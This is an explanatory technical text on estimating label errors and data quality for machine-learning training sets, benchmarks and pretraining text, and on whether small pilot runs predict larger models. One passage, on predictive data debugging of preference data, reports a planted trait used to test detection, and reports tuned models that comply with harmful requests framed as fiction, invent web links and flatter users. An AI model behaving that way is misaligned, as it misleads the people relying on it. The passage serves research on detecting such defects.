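Confident learning is a method for finding label errors by comparing each label with the predictions of a model trained on the same dataset. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) combined several earlier ideas into a procedure that estimates how many labels are wrong and identifies the ones that probably are.

The developer first gets a prediction for each item from a model that has not trained on it, since a model that has might have memorised the label. The developer splits the dataset into four parts, trains a model on three and uses it to predict the labels in the fourth, and repeats this until every item has a prediction.

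Next, the developer sets each label's threshold to the average probability that the model gives that label on the items that have it. Suppose the dataset has 600 tickets labelled "login" and 400 labelled "password", and the thresholds are 0.80 for login and 0.70 for password. A ticket's likely true label is the one whose probability reaches its threshold, or the most probable of these if several do.

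| Ticket | Given label | Probability of login | Probability of password | Likely true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | login | 0.95 | 0.05 | login |
| B | login | 0.20 | 0.80 | password |
| C | login | 0.40 | 0.60 | not counted |
| D | password | 0.85 | 0.15 | login |

Tickets B and D are suspected label errors. A simpler method that always accepts the model's top guess would also flag C, but C's probability of 0.60 is below the typical probability for a password ticket. Using a separate threshold for each label also corrects for a model that is generally overconfident about one label.

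Counting all 1,000 tickets in this way might give the following table.

| Given label | Likely login | Likely password | Not counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| login | 450 | 50 | 100 | 600 |
| password | 15 | 285 | 100 | 400 |

The developer then scales up each row to include the tickets that were not counted. In the login row, 50 of the 500 counted tickets are likely to be about passwords, which becomes 60 out of 600. In the password row, 15 out of 300 becomes 20 out of 400. Adding the two rows gives an estimated noise rate of 80 out of 1,000, or 8%.

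The table also shows the direction of the errors. An estimated 440 tickets are really about passwords, and 60 of them (14%) have the login label. Of the 560 that are really about logins, only 20 (4%) have the password label. The overall error rate of 8% doesn't show this imbalance, which can move the boundary between the two topics.

Finally, the developer ranks the tickets from lowest to highest by the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. Ticket D scores −0.70, B −0.60 and C −0.20. A reviewer with limited time can start at the top of the list.

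Northcutt and colleagues prove that the procedure finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones if three conditions hold. The chance of an error must depend only on the true label, each class must have more correct labels than wrong labels of any one kind, and the model's probabilities must not be too far off. Most human errors are item-dependent, which violates the first condition.

Consistent errors also affect the model used to find them. If annotators regularly file one type of login question under passwords, the model learns to do the same and does not flag those labels. On the scanned documents, confident learning estimated a noise rate of 2.0% to 6.0%, while reviewers found 11.8% of labels wrong or doubtful. The method found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports that the errors confident learning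 found in CIFAR-10 did not match the ones people recognised.

A pretrained language model can help find label errors because not all of its knowledge comes from the faulty labels. In *Working with Label Errors in NLP*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) fine-tuned such models and ranked held-out items by loss. Reviewing the small share of items with the highest loss uncovered a large share of the errors, and this worked better than a more complex detection method. But real errors were harder to find than random ones, which had distinctly higher losses, so a developer who tests a detector by flipping labels at random will overestimate how many real errors it finds.

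### Estimates for safety datasets

*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) estimates label errors in 11 datasets used to train harmless language models. Seven consist of online comments labelled for insults, threats and other offences, and four of conversations with an AI assistant. The method works like the calculation with three labellers, but uses similar texts instead of extra people. It assumes that a text and its two nearest neighbours have the same true label, and estimates the error rates from how often the three recorded labels agree. It then flags the items whose labels fit worst with those of their neighbours.

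The procedure flagged 6.16% of labels on average, from 2.2% for obscene comments to 15.1% for Anthropic's Harmless dataset. People checked only some of the flagged labels, so these figures are estimates of suspicious labels rather than counts of confirmed errors.

The highest figure, 15.1%, results partly from how Zhu and colleagues prepared the data. The Harmless dataset consists of pairs of conversations, with a label for the less harmful one. They split the pairs and labelled one conversation harmless and the other harmful, although both could be harmful. When they left the pairs intact, the estimate fell to 5.4%.

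The estimated error rates are also hard to reconcile with the data. For toxicity, they imply that 29.7% of harmless comments and 77.3% of toxic ones are labelled toxic. At least 29.7% of all comments would then be labelled toxic, but only about one label in eleven in the comment datasets is positive. Unless the estimate comes from a rebalanced sample, the assumption about neighbours must often fail for these comments. This is plausible because adding "not" to a sentence can change its label without changing its neighbours much.

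Later estimates for HH-RLHF, which includes the Harmless data, vary even more. In 25% of pairs, a trained model in *RLTHF* (2025) preferred the response that people had rejected. Reversing those labels gave a better model after further training. If the model improved because the reversal corrected more labels than it spoiled, at least 12.5% of the original labels were wrong. This estimate is only suggestive, because the reversed labels may also have helped by being more consistent.

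*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) computed an influence score for each of 8,552 test pairs and flagged the 450 with the most unusual scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors among them.

| Estimate for Anthropic's preference data | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| Labels that did not fit their neighbours, pairs split (Zhu and colleagues) | 15.1% |
| Labels that did not fit their neighbours, pairs intact (Zhu and colleagues) | 5.4% |
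| Pairs in which a trained model preferred the other response (*RLTHF*) | 25% |
| Flagged test pairs that one model confirmed as wrong (*First-Order In-Context Shapley*) | 2.2% |
| Flagged test pairs that at least two models confirmed as wrong (*First-Order In-Context Shapley*) | 1.4% |

The two lowest figures count only errors among the flagged pairs, so they don't estimate the overall noise rate. Of the flagged pairs, 31.5% contained errors, about 1.7 times the rate for random pairs, which implies a rate of nearly 19% for random pairs. A developer could reasonably put the noise rate of this dataset anywhere between 5% and 25%. By the formula for flipped binary labels, the effective data size would be 81% of the actual size at a 5% noise rate and 25% at a 25% noise rate.

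### Estimates for test sets

Test sets are useful evidence about labels because researchers have checked them more thoroughly than training sets. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied confident learning to ten test sets. They then had five crowd workers review each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where they used a random sample of the flagged items. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

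| Dataset | Items | Flagged | Flagged items confirmed as wrong | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10,000 | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 9,996,437 | 533,249 | 73% | 3.90% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
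| QuickDraw (sketches) | 50,426,266 | 6,825,383 | 75% | 10.12% |

The average error rate across all ten datasets was 3.3%, and workers confirmed errors in 51% of the flagged items. On the two cleanest datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, most of the flags were false alarms. The procedure flagged 1% of MNIST's labels, but only 0.15% of all its labels were demonstrably wrong.

The researchers call 3.3% a lower bound because they did not check the items that confident learning had not flagged, which can contain many errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method from exam design to flag suspect questions. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. If 3% of ImageNet's unflagged labels were also wrong, its error rate would be 8.5% instead of 5.8%. A developer should therefore check random samples of both the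 flagged and unflagged items, then average the two error rates, weighted by the size of each group.

In another sense, 3.3% may be too high, because it includes items with no single right answer. Of the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet, workers agreed on a different label for 1,428. They thought both labels applied in 597 cases and neither applied in 293, and they reached no majority in 598. On IMDB, they agreed on the opposite label for only 173 of the 725 confirmed errors, and those 173 make up 0.7% of the dataset.

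More recent audits have found higher rates, partly because they use stronger models and cover harder questions. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) compared existing labels with the judgements of language models and found error rates of 6% to 21%. When the models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, they were right in just over two-thirds of cases, so even these labels needed checking. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, contain errors. Its own audit of 15 Arabic test sets removed 3,634 of 69,168 items, or 5.3%. The share ranged from 0.6% of a set about culture to 18.2% of a medical one. The reviewers checked only questions where at least one strong model's answer differed from the answer key, so they could not find errors in the key that all the models matched.

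In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), five copies of an AI agent checked 1,047 answers to medical calculation problems and flagged an even larger share, 279 or 26.6%, as likely errors. Physicians reviewed seven of the flagged answers and agreed with the flag each time. But that result is compatible with only 65% of the flags being right, in which case 17% of all the answers would be correctly flagged as errors.

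Models used as checkers can also have learned the errors they are supposed to find. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found that one leading reward model agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models. This suggests that its training data included the benchmark or its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmark. The paper traces many of the errors to automatic labelling rules and to older datasets that researchers copied without checking, and errors that share a source in this way are likely to be consistent.

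### Measures for raw text

Pretraining text has no labels to compare, so developers measure other properties and treat them as signs of noise. Each measure detects only some kinds of noise.

| Measure | Finds | Misses | Often flags by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate detection | Copied pages, boilerplate | Errors that occur only once | Quotations, licences |
| Language identification | Text in the wrong language, some gibberish | False or badly written text in the right language | Short texts, dialects, mixed languages |
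| Character and repetition rules | Decoding errors, menus, spam | Fluent falsehoods | Code, tables, mathematics |
| Perplexity under a reference model | Gibberish, scrambled sentences | Fluent falsehoods, boilerplate | Rare subjects, unusual styles |
| Model-based quality ratings | Advertisements, broken formatting, poor writing | Well-written falsehoods | Useful text in an informal style |
| Language models that search for defects | Recurring defects, including ones nobody expected | Rare defects, falsehoods that the model would repeat | Correct but unusual notation |

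Wu cites studies in which 3% to 14% of the tokens in web datasets were in text that appeared almost identically in several documents. This percentage isn't a noise rate, because duplicated text can be correct. But copying can turn one mistake into a consistent error, so a developer should know which errors occur in copied text.

Simple filters can miss sentence pairs that aren't translations of each other. To prepare their clean translation data, Subramanyam and colleagues removed near-duplicates, used a language classifier with a confidence threshold of 0.8 and discarded long sentences. They assigned Q = 1 to the remaining 101 million pairs. None of these filters checks whether the German sentence translates the English one, so two fluent but unrelated sentences would pass all of them.

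Perplexity is good at finding gibberish, because random tokens have a far higher loss than ordinary text, but a false statement barely changes a page's average loss. If one wrong word adds 10 nats to the loss on a page of 1,000 tokens, the average rises by 0.01 nats, far less than the normal difference between two good pages. Repetitive boilerplate is easy to predict, so very low perplexity isn't a sign of quality either. In *Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on the text with the lowest perplexity did worse than one trained on a random selection.

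Zhuang and colleagues also developed ratings for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness. They define a clean text as one with complete sentences, no stray characters, a suitable length and few links, advertisements or irrelevant passages. They had Llama-3.3-70B rate 500,000 documents on a five-point scale for each quality, and trained a much smaller model to reproduce the ratings. They then published 25 measures for a dataset of 627 billion tokens, including these four ratings, word counts and similarity to Wikipedia.

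The small models reproduced the ratings with F1 scores of 87% to 92%. These scores measure agreement with Llama's ratings, so if Llama systematically underrated a certain kind of text, a small model could copy the mistake and still score well. The four qualities don't include factual accuracy, so a well-formatted article that gives Copenhagen as the capital of France could get the highest ratings for cleanliness and readability. Wu notes that researchers have no agreed definition of data quality, so two quality scores for the same dataset may measure different things.

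To measure factual errors, a developer has to check facts. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto did this for a few subjects by searching web pages for the answers to exam questions. The method gives a noise rate for each subject, which is more useful than an average over all text, but it works only for questions with known answers.

### An audit of 672 billion tokens

Language models can also look for defects without a fixed list. *AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation* (Mi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on 672 billion tokens of academic web text in eight categories. In each round, one model read 100 random documents from a category and described their defects, such as badly rendered equations, broken citations and code mixed with corrupted symbols. A second model wrote cleaning instructions, a third applied them to 500 documents, and a fourth scored 50 of the results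 and reported what the instructions had missed. After 30 rounds, the team applied the best instructions to the whole category.

Thirty rounds of 100 documents give 3,000 per category, which is enough to include almost any defect that affects more than 0.1% of documents, although the model may not recognise it.

Cleaning removed a quarter of the tokens, leaving 504 billion. The table shows the size of each category before and after cleaning, in billions of tokens. The division into higher and lower quality comes from the original dataset.

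| Subject | Higher quality | Removed | Lower quality | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7 → 5 | 29% | 6 → 6 | 0% |
| Computer science | 32 → 24 | 25% | 107 → 78 | 27% |
| Medicine | 52 → 29 | 44% | 164 → 132 | 20% |
| Other sciences | 71 → 51 | 28% | 233 → 179 | 23% |
| Total | 162 → 109 | 33% | 510 → 395 | 23% |

These percentages measure how much text the procedure removed, not how much was noise. It removed a third of the higher-quality text but less than a quarter of the lower-quality text, which would be odd if it removed only what was wrong. Each category had its own instructions, and some were probably stricter than others. The removed text also includes duplicates and incomplete fragments, which may contain no errors. A model trained on the cleaned text scored about 4 points higher on average than one trained on the original, so much of the removed material was probably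 worth removing. Estimating the noise rate would require checking random samples of both the removed text and the text that remained.

### Estimating Q

The scaling law with a quality term needs a single number for the whole dataset. If the developer has a corruption rate from a random sample, Q is one minus that rate. For datasets with several kinds of defect, Subramanyam and colleagues give a six-step guide:

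1. Choose a small, trusted reference dataset to represent Q = 1.
2. Choose measurable signs of poor quality that matter for the task, such as the share of garbled documents.
3. Combine them into a deficiency score Δ = μ₁Δ₁ + μ₂Δ₂ + …, where each Δ is one measurement and each μ is its weight.
4. Calculate Q = e^(−Δ), which always lies between 0 and 1.
5. Check on a small validation set that Q tracks performance or the loss of meaning.
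6. Train on several subsets with different Q and fit the constants B, β and γ.

Suppose 10% of a dataset is duplicated and 5% is garbled, and the developer gives garbled text twice as much weight as duplicated text. With weights of 1 and 2, Δ is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 and Q is 0.82. With weights of 2 and 4, Δ is 0.4 and Q is 0.67, although the data is the same. This does no harm within one set of experiments, because the law uses Q^γ = e^(−γΔ), so doubling all the weights halves the fitted γ. But a developer can't combine a Q calculated this way with a published γ. The value of 0.40 for language modelling applies only to Q as defined in that experiment.

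The relative weights matter, but the guide says little about how to set them beyond suggesting judgement or small training runs with and without each defect. Judgement is unreliable here because random garbage does little harm in a separate document, while the same garbage inside real sentences does much more. Training runs require the developer to measure most of what the formula is meant to predict.

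The check in step 5 can also give false reassurance. Subramanyam and colleagues compared embeddings of clean and corrupted text and found that their similarity fell steadily as they swapped more tokens. This comparison requires a clean copy of each text, which a developer with a naturally noisy dataset doesn't have. The swaps were also random. Replacing "Paris" with "Copenhagen" would probably change the embedding very little, even though it makes the sentence false.

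Two datasets can have the same Q but very different errors. Khan and Misri's two training sets with 20% wrong labels would both get Q = 0.8, but confusable-pair noise reduced accuracy more than twice as much as the other kind. To capture such differences, a reviewer checking the random sample can record the correct answer for each error, the source of the item, whether the surrounding text makes the error obvious, and whether other items contain the same mistake.

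It takes many errors to establish a pattern. In Khan and Misri's data, 48% of disagreements fell on the confusable option, but there were only 33 disagreements, so the confidence interval runs from 33% to 65%. A sample of 860 items with a 10% noise rate would contain about 86 errors, enough to narrow the interval to about 11 points either way.

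## Whether audits and small pilot runs predict the larger model

A developer who chooses training data without training the full-sized model relies on up to three predictions. A better audit score should mean a better trained model, a ranking of datasets on small models should hold for large ones, and a lower loss should mean more correct answers. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold, and the errors add up. Suppose each prediction is right 80% of the time when comparing two datasets, and the errors are independent. A chain of two predictions then gives the right answer 68% of the time, when both are right or both are wrong. A chain of three gives it 61% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

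### From an audit score to a trained classifier

Ha, Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility*, tested the first step on machine-written training examples. The examples were for sorting news by topic and classifying sentiment in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. For each of the eight task-language pairs, five methods each selected 64 examples from the same pool. The researchers trained a classifier on each selection plus the same 64 real examples.

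The naive method took the first 64 examples. A method modelled on an earlier system, AlpaGasus, took those that a language model rated highest for quality, and one modelled on DEITA also considered complexity and variety. The researchers' own methods, CoSDA-EQ and CoSDA-V2, rejected examples that failed checks, such as one for too close a resemblance to the test data. CoSDA-EQ then chose at random from the remaining examples, while CoSDA-V2 ranked them. The classifier's score is macro-F1, which balances missed items against false alarms for each class and averages the class scores equally.

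| Selection method | Labels the judge accepted | Selected examples that failed a check | Macro-F1, all eight combinations | Macro-F1, five combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 76.7% | 48.6% | 0.167 | 0.156 |
| AlpaGasus-style | 89.0% | 24.6% | 0.202 | 0.226 |
| DEITA-style | 86.9% | 29.9% | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| CoSDA-EQ | 83.6% | 10.9% | 0.133 | 0.114 |
| CoSDA-V2 | 90.4% | 16.2% | 0.163 | 0.163 |

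V2 had the most accepted labels but came third on the task, while the naive method came second with the fewest. The Spearman correlation between the ranking by accepted labels and the ranking on the task was 0.10, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Within the eight combinations, the correlation averaged 0.04, with four positive values and four negative.

These results are weak evidence against audits, because the classifiers had learned very little. With three equally common sentiment classes, a classifier that gives every text the same label scores 0.17. In three of the eight combinations, nearly all the training sets led to the same score, so there was no real ranking to predict. Without those three, the correlation rises to 0.50 (last column of the table). This means that the two orders agree more, although Ha and colleagues describe the mismatch as stronger there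 because V2 falls further behind the AlpaGasus-style method. Even 0.50 proves little, because two unrelated rankings of five items agree at least that well 22.5% of the time.

The differences in task scores may be due to chance, and if they mostly are, no audit could predict how the methods rank. The 95% interval for the AlpaGasus-style method's advantage over the naive one runs from −0.020 to +0.093, and V2's runs from −0.079 to +0.078, so both include zero.

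The study shows that a much cleaner selection need not produce a detectable gain. One reason may be that strict checks leave too little to choose from. In Amharic, only 33.4% of candidates passed a test of whether changing the topic or sentiment changed the label as expected, compared with 53% to 59% in the other languages, and V2's selections did worse than the naive ones on both Amharic tasks. But the study used only one generator, one judge, one classifier and one random seed, so it is weak evidence about larger fine-tuning datasets and almost no evidence about pretraining.

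Quality scores have worked better where the datasets differed more and the models learned more. Goyal and colleagues gained 7.5 points in their shorter runs by filtering image–caption pairs. Mi and colleagues gained about 4 points by cleaning academic text, and Zhu and Kang gained 5.7 to 12.1 points by correcting database questions.

How well a quality score works also depends on what it measures. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025), a model trained on German text selected by one classifier did better than a model trained on unfiltered text. Text selected by another classifier, which was trained to recognise textbook-quality text, gave no improvement. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* reports that filtering with quality classifiers reliably improves benchmark results, but that training on highly rated text does not help a model learn lower-rated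 text faster. The paper therefore treats these ratings as a measure of how well the text suits the benchmarks, not of quality in general.

### Predicting behaviours from a preference dataset

An audit can also predict particular habits a model will learn, instead of giving the data an overall score. *Predictive Data Debugging*, an announcement by Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining the inside of language models, describes a way to do this with preference data. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details.

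The method runs the preferred and rejected responses through the model before preference tuning. A sparse autoencoder separates the model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. A statistical test then identifies the features whose activity differs between preferred and rejected responses. Training should strengthen the features that are more active in the preferred responses and weaken those that are more active in the rejected ones.

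The reason is that preference tuning rewards everything that goes along with being preferred. If r is the reward and β the strength of the KL penalty, the ideal trained model gives a response y to a prompt x a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β)

where π₀ is the model before training. If the reward is a sum of scores for separate concepts, each concept multiplies the probability by its own factor. With β = 0.1, a concept that adds 0.1 to the reward makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to one that is otherwise equally good. If preferred answers happen to contain more web links, the model will produce more links, even if the raters never cared about them.

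Goodfire reports that its predictions matched what models learned with an R² of 0.9. This is the company's own figure for a method it is building into a product, and it does not say in its announcement how many behaviours the figure covers. R² can also be high even when some predictions are poor, because a few large, easily predicted changes may account for most of the variation.

The team tested the method on a defect they had planted themselves. They rewrote the responses to 5% of prompts to teach the model to mention goblins, and the trained model mentioned them in about half of its responses, even in unrelated contexts. The method detected the trait, and the team could remove it. Real defects are harder to find because nobody knows in advance what they are.

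On Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs, the method traced a rise in harmful answers to pairs in which the preferred response went along with a request disguised as fiction. It also predicted that the tuned model would produce more web links, almost all of them invented, and flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions. The flattery would have been easy to miss because a general test had shown roughly no change in it. The team only partly reduced the invented links and could not fully remove the flattery. The method predicts habits rather than accuracy, and Goodfire has yet to extend it to supervised fine-tuning or to reinforcement learning with a verifier.

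### How often small models rank datasets correctly

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1,050 models to test how well small runs predict larger ones. They used 25 text datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. The datasets included C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, and versions filtered, deduplicated or mixed in different ways. They judged each dataset by its models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

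The 25 datasets form 300 pairs. For about 80% of these, the dataset that gave the better model with 150 million parameters also gave the better one with 1 billion. This percentage, called decision accuracy, counts a near-tie the same as a large difference, so many of the roughly 60 wrong choices may have made the larger model only slightly worse. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size, and the smaller run used about 2% as much compute as the larger one.

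Magnusson and colleagues tried eight methods of fitting a scaling law to several small models, and none gave better decisions than ranking small models at one size with the same compute. Fitting should in principle do better because the fitted curves can cross, as they often did for Ardalani and colleagues, but errors in the curves apparently cancel out this advantage.

Some reversals are real, however, and a more precise small experiment would not reveal them. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) tests how many times to repeat a small dataset drawn from Wikipedia. With 35 million parameters, 36 repetitions gave a lower average loss than 24. With 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions were better by 0.139 nats. Running more random seeds at 35 million parameters would only have confirmed that 36 repetitions were better at that size.

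DataDecide's largest models are also small by current standards. Training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took about 50,000 times as much compute as training one of them. The 80% figure applies to predictions across a roughly fiftyfold increase in compute, and developers often need to predict across much larger increases.

### Noisy benchmarks and too few seeds

Part of the error in pilot runs comes from the benchmarks. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, and its noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints (copies saved at the end of training). Both are divided by the average score. Small models ranked DataDecide's datasets correctly more often on benchmarks with a higher ratio of signal to noise, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks.

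Small models often cannot solve a task, so their accuracy on it cannot be used to judge the data. A finer measure is bits per byte, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. A model that cannot produce the correct answer may still assign it a higher probability after training on better data. The table gives the decision accuracy when models with 150 million parameters are used to predict the results of models with 1 billion.

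| Benchmark | Using the usual score | Using bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Average of 30 benchmarks | 77.0% | 83.7% |

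The gain for mathematics may be less useful than it looks. Magnusson and colleagues found that the probabilities small models assigned to correct answers predicted larger models' accuracy on programming but not on mathematics. On mathematics, the small models' probabilities predicted only the larger models' probabilities for correct answers, which a developer may not care about.

Heineman and colleagues also improved decisions by averaging scores over the last few checkpoints and by dropping noisy parts of a benchmark. Using only 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. They suggest that wrong answer keys may be one cause of noise, because 10 of the 20 subjects with at least 5% faulty questions were among the 20 noisiest relative to their signal. This is weak evidence, since about seven would be expected by chance.

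Averaging checkpoints does not remove the differences between runs with different random seeds. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between such runs was as high as 2 points on most individual benchmarks for some of DataDecide's datasets. With a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a true 1-point difference between two datasets four times out of five would take about 63 runs on each. An average over ten benchmarks varies less, but a pilot with one run per dataset can still detect only fairly large effects.

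Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, report predictions that need much less compute. They had small models read worked solutions written by a stronger model, and measured how often the solution's next token was among the small model's five most likely guesses, giving more weight to common tokens. With this measure, models with only 4 million parameters ranked more than 85% of DataDecide's pairs correctly, using about one hundred-thousandth of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter run. However, the team picked this measure as the best of 80 by comparing them on these same datasets. They say that no single measure works best everywhere, so a developer with new datasets would not know which one to trust.

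### The learning rate can decide the winner

Pilot runs usually train on every dataset with the same settings to keep the comparison fair. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, show that this can lead to the wrong choice of dataset. They trained a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters separately on DCLM-Baseline and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. DCLM-Baseline gave the better model at one learning rate, but the deduplicated version gave the better model at a slightly higher rate. In the full-sized run, engineers would tune the learning rate to the chosen dataset.

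A single training step shows how this can happen. If g is the gradient on the training data, v the gradient on the test text and H the curvature of the test loss, a step with learning rate η changes the test loss by about

−η · (v·g) + (η²/2) · gᵀHg

The first term is the reduction in loss from moving in a useful direction, and the second is the increase from overshooting. Suppose the first term is 10η for dataset A and 9η for dataset B, where η is the learning rate, and the second is 60η² for A and 20η² for B. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.094 and B by 0.088. At 0.05, A lowers it by 0.35 and B by 0.40, so the better dataset depends on the learning rate.

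Wang and colleagues therefore recommend a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, which makes the second term negligible. They tested this on 23 datasets with models of up to 1 billion parameters, tuning the larger models separately for each dataset. The rank correlation between the small and the tuned larger models was below 0.75 with usual learning rates and above 0.92 with very low ones. Choosing the dataset that looked best at a usual learning rate could raise the larger model's loss by more than 0.25, about five times the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.

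A very low learning rate is suitable for ranking datasets but not for estimating how much noise harms a model, because it made corrupted text look almost harmless in Subramanyam and colleagues' runs. The ranking at such a rate mainly reflects how similar the training text is to the test text, so it could miss false statements that are fluently written. Wang and colleagues also made only one pass through each dataset, so their result does not cover filtered datasets that a full-sized run would have to repeat.

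The alternative is to tune every small run properly, which takes more runs than most developers expect. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with randomly chosen settings. When they used only the best of 4 settings at each size, the results did not follow a scaling law. With the best of 64, a scaling law was visible, and with the best of 256, it accurately predicted the results of larger models. Only 7.9% of settings brought a 4-million-parameter model within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model.

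At about four characters per token, 0.1 bits per character is almost 0.3 nats per token, which is larger than most of the noise effects a pilot run is meant to measure. A poorly tuned comparison of clean and noisy data can therefore easily reflect the settings more than the data. Tuning small models at least takes little compute, since a single run with 1 billion parameters uses as much as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

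Lourie and colleagues warn against extrapolating far, even with good tuning. When they fitted the same law to separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but had widely different floors. Ardalani and colleagues' fits have the same weakness.

### From loss to task accuracy

Developers usually convert loss to accuracy in two steps. They predict the loss from the compute, and then use an S-shaped curve fitted to smaller models. Magnusson and colleagues use

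accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

where L is the loss, b the accuracy from guessing, a the most that a model can gain over guessing, and L₀ the loss at which it has gained half of that. k sets the steepness and is negative because accuracy falls as loss rises.

For an invented four-option test with b = 0.25, a = 0.7, k = −5 and L₀ = 2.5, lowering the loss from 2.50 to 2.45 raises accuracy from 60% to 64%. Lowering it from 3.50 to 3.45 raises accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The same improvement in data can therefore noticeably raise a larger model's accuracy while barely changing a smaller model's.

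Loss alone can show which dataset gives the more accurate model only if the curve relating loss to accuracy is the same for every dataset. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this with more than 6,000 checkpoints. Some of the models were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and others on C4 or versions of The Pile, a mixture of many sources. The paper compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to common benchmarks.

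Models trained on the same text fell on nearly the same curve relating loss on general text to loss on a task, even when their size, optimiser settings or architecture differed. Changing the training text shifted the curve, and even removing duplicates from The Pile shifted it slightly. Two datasets can therefore give models the same loss on general text but different results on a task. The study measured loss on the task's answers rather than accuracy, and predicting accuracy would add another source of error.

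The choice of test text can also change which dataset looks better. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection. The RedPajama models were better at answering questions in a conversation when the models had equal loss on C4, but the C4 models were better when they had equal loss on program code. Accuracy improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) from an earlier study. On the others, accuracy was too noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or at some point got worse.

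Loss can be misleading even within a single training run. Patel and colleagues tried to predict the final accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from the first 6% of its training steps. Curves based on loss were off by an average of 5.9 points across ten benchmarks, and curves based on the worked solutions were off by 2.4. The loss-based curves were still more accurate on three of the benchmarks, so neither method is reliable for a single task.

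Further training can again weaken the link between pretraining loss and task performance. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models trained on the same data with different amounts of weight decay. In three of five groups, some models with lower loss after pretraining did worse on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning than models with higher loss.

Noise can also make accuracy predictions based on loss too low or too high. In Liu and Jin's experiment, half-random targets raised the loss by roughly 0.7 nats. Adding that increase to the loss in the invented example would lower the predicted accuracy from 60% to 27%. That prediction would probably be too low, because most of the increase came from hedging, which seldom changes a model's top answer. Plausible falsehoods can make the prediction too high, because they can make a model answer a question wrongly while barely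 changing its average loss.

Lower loss does go with higher benchmark accuracy in some experiments that vary the data. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), which compares ways of getting more training out of a limited dataset, models of every size and strategy fell on a single curve relating loss to average accuracy on five benchmarks. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports less consistent results for models with 150 million parameters. Every method that randomly altered the training text gave lower loss and higher average accuracy than the baseline, but the methods' ranking by loss only weakly matched their ranking by accuracy. A difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only 1 or 2 points of accuracy, which is within the variation between runs.

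### Conditions under which predictions have held

Audit scores have identified better data when they measured a defect that mattered for the task, the datasets differed substantially in that defect, and the trained models had learned enough for their results to differ by more than chance. Small differences in audit scores have not been useful for choosing between closely matched datasets.

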